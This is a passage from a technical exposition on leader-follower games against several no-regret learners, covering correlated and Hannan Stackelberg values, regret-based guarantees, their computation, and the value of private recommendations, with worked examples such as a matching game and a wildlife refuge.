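D'Andrea's first game has no tie to break. Both (T, L) and (B, R) are strict equilibria, and in each, a learner that changes its action alone loses a full point. A small change in a commitment changes the learners' payoffs only slightly, so both would remain equilibria. The operator can make B strictly better than T against a particular action of learner 2, but B is already strictly better against R. Whether learner 1 settles on B depends on whether learner 2 plays R, which in turn depends on what learner 1 has been playing.

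The counting argument fails for the same reason. Learner 1 earns 1 more from B than from T when learner 2 plays R, and 1 less when learner 2 plays L. As long as the learners stay at (T, L), learner 1's regret for not playing B falls by 1 every round, reaching minus a million after a million rounds. A long run of wrong replies therefore makes the learners less likely to leave (T, L).

A further problem with the matching game is that choosing among its Nash equilibria would not matter to the operator. Learner 1 plays T a third of the time and learner 2 plays L two thirds of the time, which no Nash equilibrium allows. If they drew their actions independently with those frequencies, they would match in only 4/9 of the rounds, and learner 1 could earn 2/3 by always playing T. Because they share a history, they can match in 2/3 of the rounds, which is just enough to remove the regret.

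### Giving the operator a real choice

The operator has only one action in each of the two games, so it has no commitment to choose. Adding a second action helps only if it affects the learners enough. Suppose the operator in the first game can also pay a bonus, which raises learner 1's payoff by 3 if it plays B and lowers the operator's payoff by 0.6 whatever the learners do.

| Probability of the bonus | Learner 1's average bonus for B | Strict equilibria | Operator's payoff there |
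|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (T, L) and (B, R) | 0 and 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | (T, L) and (B, R) | −0.12 and 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | (T, L) and (B, R) | −0.18 and 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | (B, R) | 0.76 |

Small probabilities leave the operator worse off, since it pays for the bonus and the learners may still stay at (T, L). Once the probability exceeds 1/3, B is better for learner 1 whatever learner 2 does, so the regret argument works again, applied first to learner 1 and then to learner 2. At 0.4, B's advantage over T for learner 1 is at least 0.2 per round, so if each learner's regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, learner 1 plays T at most 5,000 times. Learner 2 then faces B in nearly every round and can play L at most 11,000 times. The operator averages at least 0.73 per round.

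With one learner, the operator could give up as little of its optimistic value as it liked. Here it must give up at least 0.2 of that value to be sure of (B, R), however long the game lasts.

With the bonus at 0.4, the follower game is dominance-solvable, because repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves a single outcome. Viossat (2009) points out in *Is having a unique equilibrium robust?* that every such game has a unique correlated equilibrium, so learners with vanishing internal regret must end up there. Viossat also proves that after any sufficiently small change in the payoffs, the correlated equilibrium is still unique and uses the same actions. The operator therefore keeps its guarantee even if it has slightly misjudged the learners' payoffs. Uniqueness is less robust for Nash equilibria. Viossat describes a three-player game with a unique Nash equilibrium in which an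 arbitrarily small change to a payoff creates infinitely many.

#### Learners that control only external regret

When learners have more than two actions and only their external regret vanishes, dominance is a less reliable guide to what they will play. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give an example in which two learners earn 1 each for matching on A or on B. Each also has a copy of both actions that works identically but earns slightly less, say by 0.1, so the copies are strictly dominated. If the learners alternate between matching on the copies of A and matching on the copies of B, each averages 0.9, while always playing the original A would have earned 0.5. They therefore have no external regret, even though they play only dominated actions. The paper also gives a dominance-solvable game whose Hannan set contains more than its equilibrium.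 Regret matching does reach the equilibrium in two-player dominance-solvable games, but to rely on this the operator has to know that the learners use regret matching or something similar.

An exact test for external regret comes from Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*. Fix a commitment $y$ and a joint action $a^*$ that the operator wants. They prove that $a^*$ is the only member of the Hannan set if and only if there are positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that

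$$\sum_i \gamma_i \left[ u_i^y(a) - u_i^y(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \right] < 0 \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

Each bracket is what learner $i$ gains by playing $a_i$ instead of its part of the target, given what the others are doing. Some learners may gain, as long as the others lose more. The condition also leads to a bound like the one for a single learner. If the left-hand side is always at least $\kappa$ below zero, adding up the learners' regrets shows that the number of rounds $N$ in which they play anything other than $a^*$ satisfies

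$$N \le \frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_i \gamma_i R_i(T).$$

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate how much weaker this is than dominance with two drivers on a circular road. Each driver can pay for parking or park illegally in a space of their choice. An inspector starts at a random space, goes round in a fixed direction and fines only the first offender found. If there are ten spaces and parking costs 5, a driver who parks just beyond another offender has a one in ten chance of a fine, so paying for parking is dominant only if the fine exceeds 50. But a fine above 10 is enough to make both drivers pay for parking in nearly every round. If both park illegally, they incur one fine between them, which exceeds the 10 that parking would have cost them together, so at least one of them builds up regret. With a fine of 12, the number of rounds in which anyone parks illegally is at most half the drivers'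 combined regret. With a fine of 8, two offenders lose 4 each on average, so both can keep parking illegally without regret.

The operator's preferred outcome may also be a mixture. Viossat notes that almost all two-player zero-sum games have a unique correlated equilibrium. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors is one of these games, so two internal-regret learners who play it tie a third of the time in the long run. External-regret learners could tie in every round by cycling through rock against rock, paper against paper and scissors against scissors. According to Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, the Hannan set can consist of a single mixed outcome only if exactly two players randomize, over two actions each, in a game like matching pennies.

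#### Prices and quantities

In many markets, sellers can choose from a continuous range of actions. For such games, Neyman (1997), in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*, shows that there is only one correlated equilibrium if the action sets are convex and compact and the game has a smooth, strictly concave potential. A potential is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action.

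Take a marketplace owner that charges a fee $f$ per unit, and two sellers that choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$ between 0 and 1 and have no other costs. If the price is $1 - q_1 - q_2$, the sellers' game has the potential

$$(1-f)(q_1+q_2) - q_1^2 - q_2^2 - q_1 q_2,$$

which is strictly concave. In the unique correlated equilibrium each seller offers $(1-f)/3$. The owner earns most with a fee of 1/2, which brings in 1/6 per round, and learners with vanishing internal regret will let it earn that.

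Neyman's theorem does not cover the Hannan set. *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* (2021) cites a game that meets the theorem's conditions and has a unique correlated equilibrium, but its Hannan set also contains a more efficient outcome.

The owner in this example is still safe. With a fee of 1/2, the sellers' combined regret for not always offering 1/6 is exactly the sum over all rounds of $(q_1 + q_2 - 1/3)^2$. If that regret is 2,000 after a million rounds, average total sales are within 0.045 of 1/3, and the owner earns at least 0.14 per round. The sellers' split of those sales may never settle, but it does not affect the owner's income. A game like the one cited in *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games* offers no such protection in general.

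### How much depends on the tie-breaking

D'Andrea chose the learners' behaviour in the matching game by hand. When a learner has no positive regret, its next action depends on the last joint action. After (T, L), for instance, learner 1 switches to B and learner 2 to R. Since no regret is ever positive, these choices determine every action after the first round. The part of the rule that guarantees low regret would apply only if the other learner left the cycle.

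Ordinary learning rules would not sustain this cycle. Learner 2 plays L in two thirds of the rounds, so T would have earned learner 1 twice as much as B. Yet learner 1 plays B in two thirds of the rounds. A mean-based learner, such as one that uses exponential weights (also known as multiplicative weights), would soon play B only rarely.

Such learners would not hurt the operator in any other way in the long run either. The operator gets 1 at (T, R) and −1 at (B, L), so its average payoff is the share of rounds with T minus the share with L. The learners have identical payoffs, which makes their game a potential game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player potential games the shares converge to those of Nash equilibria under regret matching and several related rules, and they extend their method to exponential weights. In every Nash equilibrium of the matching game, T and L have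 equal shares, so the operator's average payoff tends to 0, its Stackelberg value.

In larger games this convergence may take too long to be useful. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*, construct two-player games with identical payoffs in which the number of rounds regret matching needs to get close to a Nash equilibrium is exponential in the number of actions. Meanwhile, the record of play approaches the Hannan set at the usual speed. The delay arises because the learner won't try an action with a very negative regret until that regret rises above zero. The variant regret matching+ avoids this problem by resetting negative regrets to zero after every round.

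The first game needs no special tie-breaking. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, a learner leaves its last action only if another action has positive regret, and at (T, L) this is true for neither learner. The version that Anagnostides and colleagues study likewise repeats its last strategy when no regret is positive. With exponential weights, each round at (T, L) makes both learners more likely to return to it. The same is true of (B, R), where the learners get the same payoffs as at (T, L). If they start with even odds, they are equally likely to settle on either, so the operator can expect about 1/2 instead of 1.

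*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) proves a general version of this for a large family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. If play starts close enough to a strict equilibrium, it converges there with high probability, even when each learner sees only the payoff of the action it chose. Mixed equilibria do not attract play in this way. For a noisy version of these rules, *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that only pure Nash equilibria can be limits. Both (T, L) and (B, R) are strict, so an operator that wants (B, R) has to rely on a favourable start.

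Ordinary rules can also take the operator below its pessimistic value, though in a different game. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk discuss a classic example by Lloyd Shapley, in which each of two learners picks A, B or C. A learner earns 1 for playing A against B, B against C, or C against A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an operator with a single action earns 1 whenever the learners choose the same letter. In the only Nash equilibrium both learners mix evenly, so both Stackelberg values are 1/3. Under regret matching, the learners' frequencies either approach this equilibrium or keep circling it. If they circle, play moves through the six joint actions where the letters differ, and the operator's average payoff falls towards 0. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk compare regret matching with continuous fictitious play, an idealized process in which each player always plays a best reply to the other's past frequencies.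 In Shapley's game, that process leads to the cycle from almost every starting point.

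## The correlated Stackelberg value and why the operator can secure it

In the matching game, learners with no regret of any kind held the operator to −1/3 per round, below both of its Stackelberg values. D'Andrea therefore changes the benchmark to the correlated Stackelberg value, $v_{\text{corr}}$, for which each commitment is evaluated at the follower game's worst correlated equilibrium for the operator.

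D'Andrea proves that if every learner has vanishing internal regret, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ the operator can play one fixed mixture throughout and expect a total payoff of at least $(v_{\text{corr}} - \varepsilon)\,T$ once $T$ is large enough. As with a single learner, the operator has to know the learners' payoffs but not their learning rules.

### The value in D'Andrea's two games

In both games the operator has only one action, so the value is simply its payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium. Write $p_{TL}$ for the probability of (T, L), and so on. The learners earn 1 each for matching, so a joint distribution is a correlated equilibrium if it satisfies four inequalities, one for each action that a draw could assign to a learner:

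$$p_{TL} \ge p_{TR}, \qquad p_{BR} \ge p_{BL}, \qquad p_{TL} \ge p_{BL}, \qquad p_{BR} \ge p_{TR}.$$

In the matching game, the operator's average payoff is $p_{TR} - p_{BL}$. The two middle inequalities imply that (B, L) is no more likely than either match, so its probability is at most 1/3 and the operator gets at least −1/3. The operator gets exactly −1/3 only when (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L) each have probability 1/3, which are their frequencies in the three-round cycle.

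In the first game, the operator's average payoff is $p_{BR} - p_{BL}$, which is at least 0 by the second inequality. The learners can hold it to 0 by always playing (T, L), so the value is 0.

The theorem is therefore true in both games, but only because it guarantees less than the claim that failed. It guarantees the operator −1/3 in the game where its pessimistic Stackelberg value is 0, and 0 in the game where its optimistic value is 1. The correlated Stackelberg value never exceeds the pessimistic one, but it can be well above what the operator could secure against arbitrary opponents. In the matching game, opponents indifferent to their own payoffs could play (B, L) forever and keep the operator's payoff at −1.

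### The proof

A learner's regret depends on the actions the operator drew, while the correlated equilibria of $G_y$ depend on payoffs averaged over $y$. Most of the proof relates the two.

Suppose the operator fixes a commitment $y$ whose worst correlated equilibrium gives the operator a utility of at least $v_{\text{corr}} - \varepsilon/2$, and draws an action independently from $y$ in every round. Let $a$ and $b$ be two actions of learner $i$. In each round where the learner plays $a$, the gain it would have made by switching to $b$, minus the average of that gain over the operator's draw, has mean zero because the learner chose its action without seeing the draw.

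These differences are bounded and uncorrelated, though not independent, since each draw affects what the learners do later. D'Andrea uses a version of the strong law of large numbers that requires only boundedness and zero correlation, so the average difference tends to zero with probability one. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average is typically no larger than about 0.001 after a million rounds. The argument requires the operator to draw afresh each round. If the operator of Conitzer's game alternated Up and Down, it would still play each half the time, but a learner could time its own actions to the alternation, and the averaged payoffs would no longer describe what the learner earns.

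The learner's internal regret vanishes, so its average gain in $G_y$ from replacing $a$ with $b$ must vanish too. If $z_T$ is the learners' record of joint play, then

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} z_T(a, a_{-i}) \left[ u_i^y(b, a_{-i}) - u_i^y(a, a_{-i}) \right] \le o(1).$$

This is the correlated-equilibrium inequality with a shrinking error. It holds for every learner and every pair of actions, so the distance between $z_T$ and the set of correlated equilibria of $G_y$ tends to zero.

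Now let $\mu_T$ be the correlated equilibrium closest to $z_T$. The operator's payoff is linear in the frequencies, so moving from $\mu_T$ to $z_T$ can cost it at most its largest absolute payoff, $\lVert u_0 \rVert$, times the distance:

$$u_0(y, z_T) \;\ge\; u_0(y, \mu_T) - \lVert u_0 \rVert \,\text{dist}(z_T, \text{CE}(G_y)) \;\ge\; v_{\text{corr}} - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} - \lVert u_0 \rVert \,\text{dist}(z_T, \text{CE}(G_y)).$$

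Once the expected distance is below $\varepsilon / (2 \lVert u_0 \rVert)$, the operator's expected average is at least $v_{\text{corr}} - \varepsilon$.

A marketplace owner plays this game only once, so a guarantee about the average over hypothetical repetitions may not be enough. D'Andrea therefore also applies the same law of large numbers to the operator's own payoffs and proves that, with probability one, the operator's realized total is at least $v_{\text{corr}}\,T - o(T)$.

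The proof uses each learner's regret only to establish that learner's own inequalities. If one of the players is not a no-regret learner, the operator can drop that player's inequalities from the minimum and keep the rest of the argument. This leaves the operator with a lower guarantee.

### When no commitment is best

D'Andrea writes the value as a maximum, but sometimes no commitment attains it, even with one learner. In Conitzer's two-by-two game, the operator can get a payoff as close to 2.5 as it likes but cannot reach it, because its worst-case payoff is only 0.5 when it mixes its two actions equally. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, therefore defines the pessimistic value as a supremum, the lowest number that no commitment's worst-case payoff exceeds. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018) recommends looking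 for a commitment that comes close to the supremum.

The game with a bonus shows how sharp the drop can be when there are several learners. It adds an operator action to D'Andrea's first game. This action raises learner 1's payoff by 3 if learner 1 plays B and lowers the operator's payoff by 0.6. The table gives the operator's payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium.

| Probability of the bonus | Operator's worst case |
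|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.45 |
| 0.3 | −0.64 |
| 1/3 | −0.70 |
| 0.34 | 0.796 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

The operator's payoff approaches the correlated Stackelberg value of 0.8 as the probability falls towards 1/3, but at exactly 1/3 it could be −0.70. Small bonuses leave the operator worse off than no bonuses, by more than the amount it pays out. They reduce how much learner 1 loses by playing B when learner 2 plays L, and (B, L) is the operator's worst outcome.

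*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) gives a general condition that rules out such drops when the followers play a form of Nash equilibrium. As the leader's commitments approach a limit, the followers' equilibria approach equilibria of the limiting game. If every equilibrium of the limiting game can be approached in this way, the limiting commitment is itself optimal. The bonus game fails this condition because (T, L) is an equilibrium at probability 1/3 but not at any higher probability.

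D'Andrea's theorem about expected payoffs still holds, since it already allows a loss of $\varepsilon$ and the operator can use a near-best commitment. The almost-sure version needs a small correction, because if no commitment attains $v_{\text{corr}}$, a fixed mixture gives the operator $(v_{\text{corr}} - \varepsilon)\,T - o(T)$, for whichever $\varepsilon$ the operator chose, rather than $v_{\text{corr}}\,T - o(T)$.

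### How many rounds it takes

The theorem gives no rate, but for a fixed commitment linear-programming duality supplies one. Look for a number $w$ and non-negative weights $\lambda_i(a_i, b)$, one for each replacement a learner could make, such that for every joint action $a$

$$u_0(y, a) + \sum_i \sum_b \lambda_i(a_i, b) \left[ u_i^y(b, a_{-i}) - u_i^y(a) \right] \ge w.$$

The largest $w$ that some weights allow is exactly the operator's payoff in the worst correlated equilibrium of $G_y$. Averaging the inequality over $T$ rounds of play shows that the operator's expected average is at least

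$$w - \sum_i \sum_{a_i, b} \lambda_i(a_i, b)\, \frac{R_i^{\text{int}}(T)}{T},$$

where $R_i^{\text{int}}(T)$ now stands for the learner's expected internal regret. The weights convert the learners' regret into the operator's loss.

In the matching game, a weight of 1/3 on learner 1 replacing B with T and 1/3 on learner 2 replacing L with R is enough. If each learner's internal regret is at most 1,000 over a million rounds, the operator averages at least −0.334 per round, which is only slightly below the long-run floor.

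The bonus game is less forgiving. If the probability of the bonus is $q > 1/3$, the weights are $3/(3q - 1)$ for learner 1 replacing T with B and 2 for learner 2 replacing L with R. With the same regret and the same million rounds, the operator can count on the following averages:

| Probability of the bonus | Long-run worst case | Guaranteed over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.335 | 0.799 | 0.197 |
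| 0.34 | 0.796 | 0.644 |
| 0.374 | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| 0.4 | 0.760 | 0.743 |

The best choice is about 0.374. As with a single learner, the operator does better to stay away from the edge, and no single rate covers all commitments because the weights grow without limit near 1/3.

*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) raises a similar concern for a leader with several followers in continuous time. It judges the leader's strategy by the worst near-equilibrium instead of the worst exact one, partly because a small change in the strategy can greatly change the set of equilibria. In that setting, the leader's value can be strictly lower under this test even as the permitted error shrinks to zero. That cannot happen in D'Andrea's finite games, where near-equilibria of a fixed follower game always approach exact ones. But after any finite number of rounds the learners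 are only near an equilibrium, and an operator that commits to 0.335 relies on them being extremely close to one.

### Learners that control only external regret

If only the learners' external regret vanishes, the same proof works with the Hannan inequalities. D'Andrea calls the resulting guarantee the Hannan Stackelberg value:

$$v_{\text{H}} = \max_{y} \min_{\mu \in \text{H}(G_y)} u_0(y, \mu),$$

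where $\text{H}(G_y)$ is the Hannan set of the follower game. Here too the maximum should be a supremum.

When each learner has two actions, this value equals the correlated Stackelberg value, because the no-external-regret and no-internal-regret conditions are then the same inequalities. The numbers in the matching and bonus games therefore also hold for external-regret learners.

With more actions, the two values can be as far apart as the operator's payoffs allow. In Viossat and Zapechelnyuk's example, each learner has two actions and an inferior copy of each. Suppose the operator earns 1 when both learners use the originals and 0 otherwise. The correlated Stackelberg value is 1, because no correlated equilibrium includes the dominated copies, but the Hannan value is 0, because external-regret learners may play only the copies. They can do this as long as the copies earn at most 1/2 less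 than the originals, so they could be giving up half their payoff in every round.

The Hannan value equals the pessimistic Stackelberg value if the game between two learners is zero-sum whatever the operator commits to, and the operator's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one learner's action. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that if two players of a zero-sum game have no external regret, their separate long-run frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. Because the operator's payoff is a sum of such terms, it depends only on these separate frequencies and not on how the learners' actions are correlated.

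The learning rule may also help, because regret matching and its relatives abandon strictly dominated actions when there are two learners. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk extend the proof to three or more learners only when each learner's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games, and they leave the general case open. An operator facing many external-regret learners should therefore plan on the Hannan value unless it knows more about the game.

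### Whether changing strategy could secure more

So far the operator has played the same mixture in every round. Against one learner with vanishing swap regret, no other strategy does asymptotically better, as *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) notes. Collina and colleagues show that with several such learners, the operator can do better by varying its play. In their example, two learners each choose 0 or 1 and want to match the operator's choice, while the operator wants them to differ from each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights and randomize independently.

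If the operator alternates 0 and 1, both learners stay close to even odds and differ in about half the rounds. If it draws from any fixed mixture, chance runs of 0s or 1s push both learners in the same direction, so they differ less often. Collina and colleagues prove an advantage for alternating of about 0.00001 per round, which doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

However, the operator cannot count on this gain unless it knows what the learners are doing. Learners that anticipated the alternation could play 0 and 1 in step with it, earning the maximum and leaving the operator with 0, which is the correlated Stackelberg value of the game. It should also be true in general that, for any strategy the operator might use, some learners with vanishing internal regret will limit the operator's payoff to the correlated Stackelberg value. The argument below is from the definitions and is not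 a published theorem.

*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) shows that for any correlated equilibrium of a two-seller pricing game, there are low-regret learners whose play converges to it. The learners follow a common schedule made of blocks of about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds, and each block contains every joint action in proportion to its equilibrium probability. If one learner departs from the schedule, the other switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. When the operator plays a fixed mixture $y$, learners of this kind could follow a schedule built from the worst correlated equilibrium of $G_y$.

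Now let the operator use any rule that chooses its mixture from the history of play, and tailor the learners to that rule. Before round $t$ they can work out the operator's mixture $y_t$ and the correlated equilibrium $\mu_t$ of $G_{y_t}$ that is worst for the operator. If they could draw their joint action from $\mu_t$, no learner could expect to gain in any round by replacing one action with another, so internal regret would vanish and the operator could not average more than $v_{\text{corr}}$ in the long run.

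The learners have no shared source of randomness, but they can coordinate without one. They keep a running total of the gain from each possible replacement, and another of the operator's payoff in excess of its worst case. Under $\mu_t$ the expected change in every total is zero or negative. So for any non-negative weights on the totals, at least one joint action makes the weighted sum of the changes zero or negative. The learners use the positive parts of the current totals as weights and play such an action, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

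The sum of the squared positive parts then grows by at most a constant per round, so no total exceeds a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$. The operator's random draws add an error of the same order. Each learner can do the calculation alone because they all see the same history. To keep its regret low against other opponents too, each learner monitors its regret and switches permanently to a standard algorithm if that regret rises well above $\sqrt{T}$.

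The technique is a form of Blackwell approachability, a method for steering the average of several quantities towards a target set. Collina and colleagues use it to prove the closest published result. They construct learners with vanishing swap regret against which the operator gains nothing by varying its play, whatever its payoffs are. But these learners let the operator reach its optimistic Stackelberg value, and even choose among the Nash equilibria. For roughly the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds, the learners measure how often the operator plays one particular action, and read that frequency as a code for the equilibrium it wants. They then play that equilibrium for as long as the operator's actions stay consistent with it. Low regret is therefore compatible with both extremes, and the operator can rely only on the correlated Stackelberg value if all it knows about the learners is that they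 have low internal regret.

### Computing the value

For a fixed commitment, finding the correlated equilibrium that is worst for the operator is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities of the learners' joint actions, and both the operator's payoff and the equilibrium inequalities are linear in them. Five sellers with ten possible prices each give 100,000 unknowns and 450 inequalities, which is manageable, but ten such sellers would give ten billion unknowns.

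Finding the best commitment is harder, because the operator's probabilities multiply the learners' probabilities in both the objective and the inequalities. If the operator could also choose the equilibrium, as it can with obedient followers, it could treat each product as a single unknown and solve one linear program. *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (2018) lists the optimistic problem with correlated followers among the easy cases for this reason. In the pessimistic problem, the operator picks one factor to raise its payoff and a hypothetical adversary picks the other to lower it, so treating the product as a single unknown would let the operator make the adversary's choice too.

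Duality removes the adversary, so the operator can maximize $w$ over commitments and weights together, subject to the inequalities used for the rate. These inequalities now contain products of the weights and the operator's probabilities, but fixing either the commitment or the weights leaves a linear program. Alternating between the two programs never lowers the guarantee, but it may stall. In the bonus game, an operator that starts with no bonus finds a weight of 1 on learner 1 replacing B with T. With that weight fixed, any bonus only adds to the operator's costs, so the guarantee stays at 0 even though 0.8 is achievable. Testing a grid of commitments avoids this problem, but it can miss a narrow range of good ones because the worst-case value jumps as the commitment changes.

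Li and colleagues use a related technique in continuous time. They let the adversary choose any behaviour for the followers, but impose a penalty that increases with the distance from equilibrium. As the penalty grows, the value of this easier problem rises to the leader's true value. The weights $\lambda_i$ play the same role in the finite game.

The optimistic and pessimistic problems are both easy with one follower, but both are hard with several followers that play Nash equilibria. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) cites a result for just two followers, in games where each player's payoff is a sum of payoffs from separate two-player games. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for either problem can guarantee even a fraction of the best value that shrinks polynomially as the game grows. If the followers play only pure strategies, an efficient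 algorithm exists for the optimistic problem, but not for the pessimistic one unless P = NP. The paper also identifies two special classes of these games in which both problems are solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of followers.

These hardness results don't carry over directly to D'Andrea's value, because the correlated equilibria of a follower game form a much simpler set than its Nash equilibria. In practice, an operator may not need the exact optimum. Any commitment, together with weights that satisfy the inequalities, proves a guarantee that the operator can check without solving the larger problem.

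## What private recommendations could be worth

D'Andrea's theorem guarantees the operator so little because the learners may coordinate in whatever way is worst for the operator. In the matching game, they can cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (B, L), which gives the operator an average of −1/3 per round. A cycle through (T, L), (B, R) and (T, R) would leave them with just as little regret, but the operator would average +1/3. An operator that could send messages would try to steer the learners towards the second cycle.

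The correlated commitment value is what the operator would earn from private recommendations if every learner obeyed whenever it had nothing to gain by disobeying. Real learners may not always do so, but the value is still the most that any operator can average against learners with no internal regret, unless the operator pays them.

### The operator's linear program

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to compute the best recommendation scheme. Each round the operator draws a joint action $(c, a)$ from a distribution $\mu$ that the learners know, plays $c$, and tells each learner $i$ only $a_i$. The best distribution solves

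$$\max_{\mu} \sum_{c,\,a} \mu(c, a)\, u_0(c, a)$$

subject to, for every learner $i$ and every pair of its actions $a_i$ and $b$,

$$\sum_{c,\,a_{-i}} \mu(c, a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ u_i(c, b, a_{-i}) - u_i(c, a_i, a_{-i}) \right] \le 0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ now means the actions of the other learners only. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

The inequality is an obedience constraint. It requires that a learner told to play $a_i$ cannot expect to gain by playing $b$ instead. If the operator never recommends $a_i$, every term is zero, so the constraint holds.

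These are the correlated-equilibrium conditions for the full game, except that the operator has no constraint. Because it has committed, it will play $c$ even when another action would give it a higher payoff. In the two-by-two game from Conitzer, the program's optimum is 2.5. Adding the operator's constraints lowers it to 1, because the operator would then play only Up. Removing constraints cannot lower a maximum, so committing is always at least as good for the operator as the best correlated equilibrium of the game without commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir had proved this earlier for two players by a different method.

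Messages with more information than a recommended action would not help. Suppose several messages would each lead a learner to play T. If the operator replaces them all with "play T", the learner knows less, but T is still its best action on average because it was the best action after each of the original messages. *The Power of Signaling* (2020) uses this standard argument, known as the revelation principle, in a related setting where the sender has private information about the state of the world. Here the operator's own draw takes the place of that state.

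### Why one follower needs no recommendation

With a single follower, the program gives the optimistic Stackelberg value. Obedience makes each recommended action a best reply to the mixture the operator plays when recommending it, so the operator's payoff is an average of payoffs it could earn by commitment alone. The operator can therefore do at least as well by committing to the mixture with the highest payoff. The same reasoning explains why a learner with vanishing swap regret limits the operator to this value.

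With two followers, the operator often cannot use just one pair of recommendations. A learner follows its recommendation because it is uncertain about the other's, and that uncertainty would disappear if the operator always sent the same pair.

### The manager, the lion and the photographer

In Conitzer and Korzhyk's example, the manager of a wildlife refuge commits first and chooses between two open places, A and B. The lion chooses among A, B and a hiding place, C, and the photographer chooses among A, B and staying at home.

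- The manager earns 2 for being in the same place as the lion, 1 if the lion is at the other open place, and 0 if it hides.
- The lion earns 1 if it avoids both humans and 0 if it meets one.
- The photographer earns 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home, and 0 for a wasted trip.

The manager's best scheme is to toss a fair coin between A and B, privately send the lion to the other open place, and always tell the photographer to stay at home. The lion meets nobody and earns its maximum of 1. The photographer knows the scheme but not the result of the toss, so by going to A or B they would find the lion half the time and earn 1 on average, no more than by staying at home. The manager earns 1 in every round.

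The manager cannot do better. The lion can guarantee itself 1 by hiding, so it will only obey a scheme in which it never meets anyone. That rules out the outcomes worth 2 to the manager. The coin also has to be fair. If the manager went to A with probability 0.6, the lion would be at B just as often, and the photographer could earn 1.2 by going there.

Without messages, the manager can earn at most 1/2. If the manager's commitment gives both A and B positive probability, the lion risks a meeting at either, so it hides and the manager gets 0. The manager must therefore commit to one place, say B. The lion is then willing to go to A only if the photographer never does, and the photographer stays away only if the lion is at A at most half the time. In the manager's best equilibrium, the lion chooses A or C with equal probability, the photographer stays at home, and the manager earns 1/2, while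 in the worst equilibrium the lion always hides.

The scheme works because the lion learns where the manager will be and the photographer does not. If the messages coordinated the two followers but revealed nothing about the manager's draw, the best case would still be 1/2, by the same reasoning. In the matching game, the operator has no draw to reveal, so the whole gain comes from correlating the learners with each other.

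Both followers are indifferent when they obey, and no change to the manager's mixture could make the lion strictly prefer leaving C, so their obedience is an assumption here.

### Public signals

Now suppose that everyone sees every message. The operator draws a message $s$ with probability $t_s$ and then uses a mixture $y_s$, and the learners play a Nash equilibrium $x_s$ of the follower game $G_{y_s}$. The operator averages

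$$\sum_s t_s\, u_0(y_s, x_s) \le V^{\text{opt}},$$

since each term is the payoff from one commitment and one equilibrium reply. A public signal can help learners settle on an equilibrium the operator likes, but it cannot lift the operator above its optimistic Stackelberg value. In the refuge, announcing the result of the coin toss to everyone would still give the manager at most 1/2, because the photographer would then know which open place the lion might visit. If the followers chose the worst equilibrium after each announcement, as *The Power of Signaling* assumes, the manager would get 0.

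Collina and colleagues construct learners that keep long-run play inside the same set of outcomes, the mixtures of commitments with Nash replies, whatever the operator does. The operator therefore cannot average more than $V^{\text{opt}}$ against them.

In the matching game, all three Nash equilibria pay the operator 0, so any public signal followed by Nash play also earns it 0. Private recommendations earn 1/3. The operator draws (T, L), (B, R) or (T, R) with equal chance and tells each learner its part:

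| Message | What the learner can infer | Payoff from obeying | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1: T | L or R, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Learner 1: B | R for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Learner 2: L | T for certain | 1 | 0 |
| Learner 2: R | T or B, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If both learners saw the whole draw, (T, R) would collapse, because either of them could then gain a full point by switching alone.

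No recommendation scheme does better in this game, because obedience limits the probabilities of (T, R) and (B, L) to 1/3 each.

Peeters and Potters (1999), in *On the Structure of the Set of Correlated Equilibria*, show where the extra payoff comes from. They study games with two players and two actions each. In most of these games, every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of Nash equilibria, so private messages achieve nothing that public ones could not. But when a game has exactly three isolated Nash equilibria, two pure and one mixed, its set of correlated equilibria has two further extreme points. Each is obtained by taking the probabilities of the four joint actions in the mixed equilibrium, setting one of the two mismatches to zero, and rescaling. In the matching game the four probabilities are all 1/4. Deleting (B, L) gives the recommendation scheme worth +1/3, and deleting (T, R)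 gives the cycle that lowers the operator's payoff by 1/3. If payoffs were independent random draws, one two-by-two game in eight would have these extra equilibria.

### A ceiling for every operator

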